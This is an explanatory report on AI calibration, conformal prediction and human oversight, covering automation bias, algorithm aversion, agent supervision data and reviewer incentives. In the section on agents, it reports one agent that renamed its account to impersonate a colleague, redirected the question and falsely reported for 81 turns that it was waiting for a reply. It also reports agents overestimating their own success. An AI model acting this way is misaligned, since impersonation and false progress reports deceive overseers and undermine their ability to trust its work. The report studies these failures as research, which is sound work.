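Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. It did worse than Google's previous generation of models, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

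Models can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on a test of difficult factual questions. A year later, its *All evaluations* shows Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy on an updated version of the test, at 79%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined), at 4%. The most accurate model is again not the best at declining when it would otherwise be wrong.

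Agreement between a model's repeated answers may be a better way to choose cases for review than its stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two, along with a signal taken from inside the model. The three did not clearly differ in calibration error, which was about 0.04 for each. But agreement did more than twice as well as stated confidence on a standard measure of how well confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. The drawback is that the model has to answer each question several times.

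### Agents that should ask for help

An agent's confidence estimate has to cover a long series of steps, and it is often far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then examined each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
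|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of the GPT estimates from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not change the order in which they ranked the solutions. The ranking score stayed at 0.58, close to chance, so the estimates were still of little use for finding the failures. Telling the second agent to look for bugs improved the ranking for Gemini and Claude, although with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

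Later work found the same tendency. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that confidence was consistently higher than the success rate under all three methods tested. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average. One alternative to the agent's own estimate is a separate model. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple one on signals from the agent's whole run, which improved both calibration and ranking across eight benchmarks.

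An agent can also pass part of a decision to a human by asking a question mid-task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well agents do this by adding three to five gaps or contradictions to each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions that addressed a real gap.

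When given all the information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the information, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions addressed no real gap, which would waste a human's time. A single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task, so success fell more steeply than the ability to spot gaps. Training can improve this skill. A smaller model rewarded for relevant questions asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

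Agents often fail to ask for help even when they have evidence that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate, because the analysing model rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. The paper also describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

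### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold can catch an error only if the machine's confidence falls below it. Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 types £300,000 by mistake. The bank's software has learned that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay, so it approves the loan with 99.9% confidence, although hardly any of the small-loan applications it learned from listed such a high income. If the bank raises the threshold for automatic approval from 90% to 99%, loan officers will review many more ordinary applications but not this one.

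A model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question won't always expose the error. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' true accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked only how consistent the answers were. The training may therefore fail to reveal confident mistakes on new subjects, where there is no record of past accuracy to correct them.

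Language can make an input unfamiliar too. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions in African languages. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points, and it was still 43 points when confidence was taken from the models' computed probabilities. In English the two methods were about equally well calibrated, so a test in English would not have shown that stated confidence was the worse choice in African languages.

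To catch such errors, the bank needs a check that doesn't depend on the software's confidence. It could flag any income far outside the usual range, or have officers review a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to turn a machine's confidence into a limited guarantee. It produces a *prediction set*, a short list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as at least 90% of the time. For a bank loan, the set might contain "will repay", "will default" or both.

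1. It holds back 99 past loans with known outcomes, which the software did not learn from.
2. It gives each loan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the actual outcome. If the software gave repayment an 80% chance, the score is 0.2 if the borrower repaid and 0.8 if the borrower defaulted.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.7.
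4. For each new applicant, it includes every answer that would score 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If an applicant has an 85% chance of repaying, the set contains only "will repay", so the software can decide. If the chance is 60%, the set contains both answers, and the case goes to an officer.

If the new application comes from the same mix of cases as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the bank ranks all the scores together. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the software is poor or badly calibrated, but poor software tends to produce more sets that contain both answers.

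The 90% is an average over all applications, so it does not apply to each applicant or to the decisions the software makes by itself. Suppose 40% of applications get both answers. Those sets always contain the right answer, so the 10% of sets that miss it all come from the other 60% of applications, which the software decides by itself. One in six of those decisions could then be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

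The average can also hide errors on a rare outcome. If 5% of applicants default, a system whose sets contain only "will repay" is right 95% of the time and misses every default. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (July 2026), Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal measured this problem on 15 public datasets, including credit default, card fraud and truck breakdowns. The standard method's sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but for the rarer cases they did so only 30.5% of the time on average. Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome raised this to 92.2%. Singh and colleagues warn that the cut-off becomes unstable with fewer than about 30 past examples of the rare outcome.

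The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. A bank might set its cut-off during a boom and still use it in a recession, when more borrowers default at the same predicted probability. The sets could then contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time, and the bank could not tell this from the sets themselves. The method also does not reliably catch the application with the mistyped income, which gets a set containing only "will repay".

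### Adding the cost of review

Singh and colleagues also calculated whether sending unclear cases to a person saves money. Their system decides a case if the prediction set contains exactly one answer, and sends it to a person if the set contains both answers or neither. A false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 10 and a review costs 0.5. The average cost per case was 0.313, about 39% less than the 0.510 for software that used the best threshold for those costs and sent nothing to a person.

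A summary table in the paper lists a much lower cost for the same method, 0.021, with 71.9% of cases going to people. At 0.5 each, those reviews alone would add an average of 0.36 per case, so the table appears to leave out the cost of review. The 39% saving is the more useful figure for an organisation that has to pay its reviewers.

Higher error costs justified more expensive reviews, as the expected-cost rule predicts. When the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50, the highest price at which review still saved money rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Under the standard settings, review stopped saving money once reviewers were wrong on 18% or more of the cases they received. These reviewers were simulated, and their error rate stayed the same however many cases they saw. Singh and colleagues expect real reviewers to make more mistakes as they tire, so a system that sends them most of its cases could push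 their error rate past 18%.

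## Do people keep more control when the stakes are higher?

When a mistake would do more harm, people often want a human to decide, even if they know the machine is more accurate. They also tend to reject algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. The pattern is less clear in everyday use of AI. People put more work into conversations about important tasks, but there is little evidence that they watch an AI agent's riskier actions more closely.

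Under the expected-cost rule, higher stakes justify more human control only where the person is more accurate than the machine. An experiment can therefore show that people keep too much or too little control only if it establishes which is more accurate.

### How people respond to alarms

Much of the laboratory work uses alarms, which are among the simplest automated decisions. A light is red when software detects a fault and green otherwise, and a person with some information of their own decides what to do.

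How readily the person should act depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a factory inspector gains one point for a correct decision, loses one for rejecting a sound item and loses two for accepting a defective one. The inspector should reject any item with more than a 40% chance of being defective. If the inspector instead loses eight points for accepting a defective item, that threshold falls to about 18%. A red light should raise the inspector's estimate of the chance of a defect and a green light should lower it, but only a little if the light is often wrong.

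Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when it goes off. *Reliance*, used more narrowly than usual, is assuming all is well when it is silent. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a visual signal using a warning light that was more informative for some groups than for others. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment.

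*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, reports that false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and how much they relaxed when there was no alert. An alarm that goes off too easily may be very reliable when it is silent, so people who stop relying on its silence are checking at the wrong time.

### Measuring the human share of a decision

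A person may have the final say and still contribute very little to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure the contribution. They ask how unpredictable the person's choice remains once the machine's output is known, as a fraction of how unpredictable it was before:

share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

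Here *X* is the person's choice, *Y* is the machine's output, and *H* is entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability in information theory.

Suppose a loan officer and the bank's software each refuse half of all applications. Without seeing the software's output, the officer's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the officer always copies the software, the output completely determines the officer's choice, and the officer's share is 0%. If they agree nine times out of ten, whichever way the software decides, about 0.47 bits of entropy remain once the output is known, so the share is 47%. An officer who ignores the software has a share of 100%, even if they decide by tossing a coin, so a large share is not necessarily useful.

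Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share people took with the share that would have earned them the most points. Sixty students played factory inspectors under the first set of payoffs above, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective. For half of the students, the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped heavily, which made these students weak judges. A coloured square showed how an automated aid had classified the item. Every student used both a weak aid, which caught 69% of defects and wrongly flagged 31% of sound items, and an accurate one, which caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%.

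| Student | Aid | Best human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students adjusted in the right direction, taking a smaller share when the aid was better and a larger one when they were better themselves. But weak judges with an accurate aid kept nearly four times the share they should have. They were worse than the aid alone at telling sound items from defective ones, so they would have scored higher by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid's coloured square. Their ratings of how much they had contributed were fairly accurate. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their ability.

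A second experiment, with 30 weak judges, compared the accurate aid from before with one that could distinguish defective from sound items equally well but was set to put far more weight on avoiding missed defects. This second aid caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of sound items. An item given a red light had only a 51% chance of being defective, while a green light was right 99% of the time.

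The students should have taken a much larger share with the cautious aid (73%) than with the other aid (12%), because its red light gave them so little information. They actually took 85% and 43%. With the cautious aid, they handled red lights almost perfectly but wrongly kept second-guessing green ones. They also rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, against 5.9 for the other aid. An organisation that sets an alarm to catch nearly every costly miss may therefore find that its staff think the alarm works poorly and waste time rechecking cases it has correctly cleared.

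The results show that people keep too much control when they are the weaker judge. But the students' own payoffs were the same throughout both experiments, so the results don't show whether people keep even more control when the stakes are higher.

### Choosing a weaker expert when consequences are grave

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human to an algorithm that performs better. Some researchers use the term for any dislike of algorithms, but preferring the human reduces accuracy only if the algorithm is better. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry out a service. The students knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They could see that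 these odds were real because a card drawn from a pack decided the outcome, with seven winning cards in ten for the algorithm and six in ten for the expert. They earned €4 for a success.

Each student saw one of six services. Three could have serious consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. The odds and the pay were always the same, yet students chose the weaker expert more often when the consequences could be serious.

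Driving and matchmaking differ in many ways besides the harm a mistake can do, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of severity. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 150 students the same business decision and varied only the stated stakes. Half were told that failure would slightly reduce the company's profit, and the rest that it could threaten the company's survival.

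| Experiment | Chose weaker expert, minor consequences | Chose weaker expert, serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, six services | 29% | 49% |
| 2026, one decision | 17% | 31% |
| 2026, business students only | 12% | 36% |

The difference in the full 2026 sample is suggestive but not conclusive. If severity had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about one in 18 experiments (*p* = 0.056). The statistical evidence is much stronger for business students, though it comes from only 99 people.

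These students relied on the algorithm less when the stakes were higher, the opposite of what they should have done under the expected-cost rule. The 2023 paper calls this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoid the better option where doing so is most harmful.

The students lost very little by choosing the expert, an average of 40 cents in the first experiment and 10 cents in the second. They also earned the same for a success whether the stakes in the story were high or low. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a description of serious consequences. Someone who stood to lose a real company might consider the odds more carefully. Some students may also have chosen the expert for reasons unrelated to success rates, such as wanting a person to answer for a wrongful conviction.

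Earlier studies disagree about whether severity affects people's aversion to algorithms. Filiz and colleagues cite work by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who found that the seriousness of an algorithm's error, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, made no difference to aversion. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that aversion did vary with the task. Neither study paid people for good results or made it clear that the algorithm was the more reliable choice, so participants might have had good reason to prefer a human.

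### When outcomes are hard to predict

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to forecasts from an algorithm or from a person, and some first saw one or both make forecasts. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing each make a mistake.

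This is a particular problem where outcomes depend heavily on chance, because even the best possible algorithm makes visible mistakes there. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti found across nine studies that people were less willing to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was less predictable. They argue that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one.

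A made-up example shows how this can favour the worse forecaster. A model that predicts house prices is always wrong by £20,000. An estate agent is exactly right half the time and wrong by £50,000 the other half, an average error of £25,000. Suppose a seller's annoyance equals the square root of the error in thousands of pounds. The model causes about 4.5 units of annoyance every time, while the agent causes either none or 7.1, an average of about 3.5. The seller therefore prefers the agent, despite the larger average error. If prices were easy to predict and the model was wrong by only £1,000, it would cause 1 unit of annoyance and the seller would choose it.

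Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose the method they thought more likely to give a near-perfect answer and that, when all else was equal, they preferred the method whose performance varied more.

Whether the preference is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. In a competition where only an exact price guess wins, it makes sense to back the erratic agent. In investment or medicine, an error twice as large often does at least twice as much harm, so the steadier method is better.

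The preference also leads people to ask for human judgement where it can add least. In the earlier loan example, people with this preference would want an officer for the nurse as much as for the newcomer, although the officer could learn something new only about the newcomer.

### Important work in a chatbot

In experiments, people choose between a human and a machine, while data from AI companies show what people do after they have chosen the machine. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from April and May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. An AI model rated the stakes of each conversation by how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many outsiders would see it and how much harm an error could do.

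A third of the conversations had no task to rate. Of the rest, 56% were rated "consequential" or "high-stakes", which is about 37% of all conversations. A carefully worded email to a client counts as consequential, while a regulatory filing or a contract with legal liability counts as high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes work, at about 24%.

| Stakes | Share of rated conversations | Users mainly reworked the output |
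|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral (private, easy to undo) | 20% | 46% |
| Operational (internal, moderate harm) | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | 12% | 52% |

People put more effort into conversations when the stakes were higher. The average length rose from 6.5 turns for the least important tasks to 12.4 for the most important, requests became more precise, and the share of users who accepted the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. People also gave Claude more freedom where errors are easy to catch. Claude did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making slides but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance, although a person asking for medical advice almost has to make the final decision.

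At the highest stakes, however, users reworked and criticised the output less often than on consequential tasks. More of them mainly asked for explanations (21% compared with 11%). They may have done so because they were reading carefully before a big decision, or because they couldn't judge a contract for themselves. Shao and colleagues warn that this could mean a "weakening of human oversight precisely where it matters most".

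Longer conversations do not prove that people check the work better. A contract needs more background than a birthday message and gives the chatbot more opportunities to misunderstand, so some of the extra turns may correct misunderstandings. A long conversation may also give the rating model more text in which to find signs that a task is important. The data end with the conversation, so they do not show whether the user then took the contract to a solicitor or signed it unread, or whether the final work was correct.

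The ratings are hard to verify. The researchers tested each rating question on ten conversations from a public dataset, where the model at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until it agreed on all ten, but this tuned the wording to those same examples. To protect users' privacy, nobody could then check the ratings against the Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The broad increase in effort is probably real, since several measures support it, but 56% is only a rough estimate.

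### How people supervise agents

The Stanford data exclude coding agents, whose users have to decide whether to approve each action or let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers them, using data from late 2025 and early 2026 on its coding agent, Claude Code, and on other companies' agents that use its models.

New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee it. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the work and step in when needed.

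This interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are a loose measure of oversight. In about a third of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can also stop a bad one by refusing it, without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

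During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users who never changed the setting looked cautious. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on several plans, noting in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

In other companies' agents, human involvement fell as tasks became harder. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that rated the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In Claude Code, users interrupted more on harder tasks, but Claude's requests for clarification rose faster. Claude asked more than twice as often on the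 most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the agent was starting much of the extra human involvement, though not necessarily at the right moments.

Supervising a machine less can be sensible if it has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The study provides much less evidence on risk. Claude rated almost a million actions for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both, which could mean that people keep risky work under closer control. It could also just reflect how rare risky actions are, since only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The study doesn't report how often people approved or interrupted actions at each level of risk, which would test the first explanation.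 The ratings are also rough. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 out of 10 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

### Handing over a choice to avoid blame

High stakes can also make people want to give up control. A manager who has to choose whom to dismiss may prefer to let software produce the list, because a decision that seems to come from a machine is easier to live with and to defend.

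Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested this with a game in which a participant divides $10 with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less money. A comparison group could use an ordinary program that followed the same steps, which let the researchers separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any software.

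Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who already planned to keep more money may have been more inclined to seek its help. But two other results support the blame explanation. People who generally cared more about others, and so had more guilt to avoid, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, as were people who thought it bore more of the responsibility.

People may attract less blame when they give a machine more control. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports that people blamed the supervisor of a fully autonomous system less than the supervisor of one that worked under supervision, which gives a manager worried about blame a reason to prefer full autonomy. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), participants read about a legal decision and rated the human's responsibility from 1 to 7. The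 average rating fell from 5.6 when AI played a small part to 3.9 when it played a large one. Some of this fall was reasonable, because the descriptions also gave the human less authority as the AI's part grew.

None of this shows that people hand over more control as the stakes rise. The game involved $10 and a choice that was uncomfortable but not difficult, and how people rate others' blame is only indirect evidence of what they would do to avoid blame themselves.

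### How far the findings agree

The firmest result is that people who judge poorly rely too little on a more accurate machine. Douer and Meyer found this in both of their experiments, to nearly the same degree, though the task was artificial and the participants were students at one university. A series of studies, mostly about forecasts, also supports the effect of unpredictability. The effect of serious consequences is less certain. Both experiments that made the algorithm's advantage clear come from the same German university, and the better-designed one found a smaller difference.

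The laboratory results suggest that people prefer to keep control, while the data on agents show that people give it up as they gain experience. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different choices. A student in an experiment decides once, in advance, whether a human or an algorithm should do the job. A programmer using an agent has already chosen the machine and is deciding how closely to watch it, having recently seen it succeed. The same person could refuse to let software read an MRI scan and then approve a hundred of an agent's commands with little scrutiny.

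Expecting blame for a mistake can also lead people either to keep a decision, so they can get it right, or to hand it to a machine, so they can share the fault. No experiment here varied the error cost, the person's accountability and the machine's advantage together, so it is unclear when one motive outweighs the other. People who keep control may still miss errors, because vigilance fades when mistakes are rare.

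## Why do human reviewers miss rare or hard-to-recognise errors?

Reviewers miss rare errors partly because their attention fades when nothing happens, and partly because a careful check seldom finds anything when the machine is nearly always right. A more accurate machine can make this worse, since its errors are rarer. Reviewers miss other errors because the machine's answer looks reasonable, or because the question has no clear right answer to check it against.

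### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed submarines that were visible on their screens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that made a small jump round a blank dial every second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and volunteers had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

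In the Mackworth clock test, observers had to spot a double jump of the pointer that was over in a moment. A loan officer who is on the loop, watching hundreds of decisions an hour, also sees a bad decision only briefly. An officer in the loop can study each file for as long as necessary, so fading attention explains less of what they miss.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can search for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner.

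Radiologists can miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe describe adding 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. In a later session, where half of the images showed cancer, radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers. That session was also an obvious test, which may have made them look more carefully.

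In further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say they have found one, but no worse at telling targets from clutter. Some of this reluctance is sensible. Suppose, as an invented example, that an odd typeface appears on 80% of forged payslips and 10% of genuine ones. If half of all payslips are forged, one with an odd typeface has an 89% chance of being a forgery. If one in a hundred is forged, the chance is only about 7%. An officer who rejects only payslips that are more likely forged than genuine will reject the one with the odd typeface in the first case and accept it in the second.

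If missing a forgery is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the officer should reject anything with more than about a 2% chance of being forged. Passing an item with a 7% chance is therefore a mistake. The officer is right to become more reluctant to reject items as forgeries become rarer, but goes too far if the change ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### Complacency and automation bias

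Automating most of a task also changes where people look. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system failed to deal with an engine fault. They noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures.

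*Complacency* means checking a machine less than the frequency and seriousness of its errors warrant. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey also examined *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, the officer follows the software's recommendation to refuse a sound applicant, although the bank statements in the file show a healthy income. They found that training and instructions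 did not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals. They argue that it overlaps with complacency, because in both cases people direct their attention away from the information that would have exposed the error.

Even skilled reviewers can miss more errors when software assists them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers judged cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. The group was small, but the result is plausible because a reader who relies on the marks will search unmarked tissue less thoroughly, and difficult cancers are the ones software is most likely to leave unmarked.

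### Harder cases and less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants, that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the hardest ones to the operator. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. This usually happens in unusual conditions and demands more skill than normal running, but the operator has had less practice because the machine has been doing the routine work. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

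Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, the people checking it may have no way to tell in real time whether a decision is right.

When software decides all the simple loan applications, officers are left with the harder ones, such as one from a newcomer with no local credit record. Experienced officers can compare that file with the thousands of ordinary ones they used to handle, but recruits who never handle ordinary applications have much less to compare it with. If a bank estimates its officers' error rate from last year's records, when they still decided every application, it is measuring people who were in better practice than next year's officers will be.

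Colonoscopy provides some of the first direct evidence of such a decline. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel by camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

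The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, and each period lasted only three months, so a change in the season, the kind of patients or some wider trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when there were none, which would require a remedy other than retraining.

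### Why careful checking becomes harder to pay for

Even a skilled and rested reviewer has to decide whether a careful check is worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that securing that effort becomes more expensive for employers as AI improves.

A simplified version of the argument needs two quantities. A careful check costs the officer effort worth *e*, and the software is wrong with probability *p*. Suppose that a careful check always finds the error, and that the bank pays a reward *R* for each one found. A check then earns the officer *pR* on average, so it is worth the effort only if

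*R* ≥ *e*/*p*

If checking a case takes effort worth £1 and the software errs on 1 case in 20, the reward for catching an error must be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. If the software errs on 1 case in 1,000, the reward must be at least £1,000.

Rewarding caught errors leaves the bank no worse off, because it pays the larger reward fifty times less often and still spends an average of £1 per check. But employers often can't tell who caught which error. They may learn only whether the final decision was right, and pay for that. When the software errs on 1 case in 1,000, an officer who approves everything unread is right 999 times out of 1,000. Checking raises the officer's chance of being paid by only a tenth of a percentage point. To make a check worth £1 to the officer, the bank would have to pay £1,000 for each right decision, and therefore on nearly every file.

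| Software's error rate | Average loss a check prevents, if an error costs £10,000 | Pay needed per right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | £500 | £20 |
| 1 in 100 | £100 | £100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 | £1,000 |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the check would prevent £10 of losses for £1 of effort, so the bank ought to want it, but can't afford it with this kind of pay. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists a rational manager's remaining choices: delaying the better AI, accepting its occasional failures without review, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

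*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as the software's error rate, *p*, falls. Checking a random sample of ordinary cases doesn't help, because the software is right on nearly all of those too. More elaborate rules may slow the growth, but Yin and colleagues show that any payment based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as errors become rarer. One way to avoid this is to plant known errors among the real cases.

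These results apply to a self-interested worker who knows the software's error rate and cannot be fined. Loan officers may also check files out of professional pride or for fear of dismissal, though Wharton maintains that professional norms alone won't sustain attention. There is some evidence that pay matters. In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different reward scheme reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

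The argument is also weaker where people can tell which cases the machine is likely to get wrong. An officer who knows that the software makes more errors on self-employed applicants can concentrate on those cases, where *p* might be 1 in 10 even if the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. Bastani and Cachon therefore prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others to AI whose rare failures could happen anywhere.

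### How a better machine can leave more errors

Rarer errors, less practice and weaker incentives can all reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. If that share falls far enough, replacing a machine with a better one increases the number of errors that get through. In this made-up comparison, officers spend 1,000 hours reviewing 10,000 decisions in each case.

| | Old software | New software |
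|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Share caught by officers | 90% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 450 | 30 |
| Errors left | 50 (0.5%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Officer hours per error caught | 2.2 | 33 |

The new software makes a fifth as many errors, yet more of them reach applicants. The bank's officers also catch far fewer errors for the time they spend reviewing.

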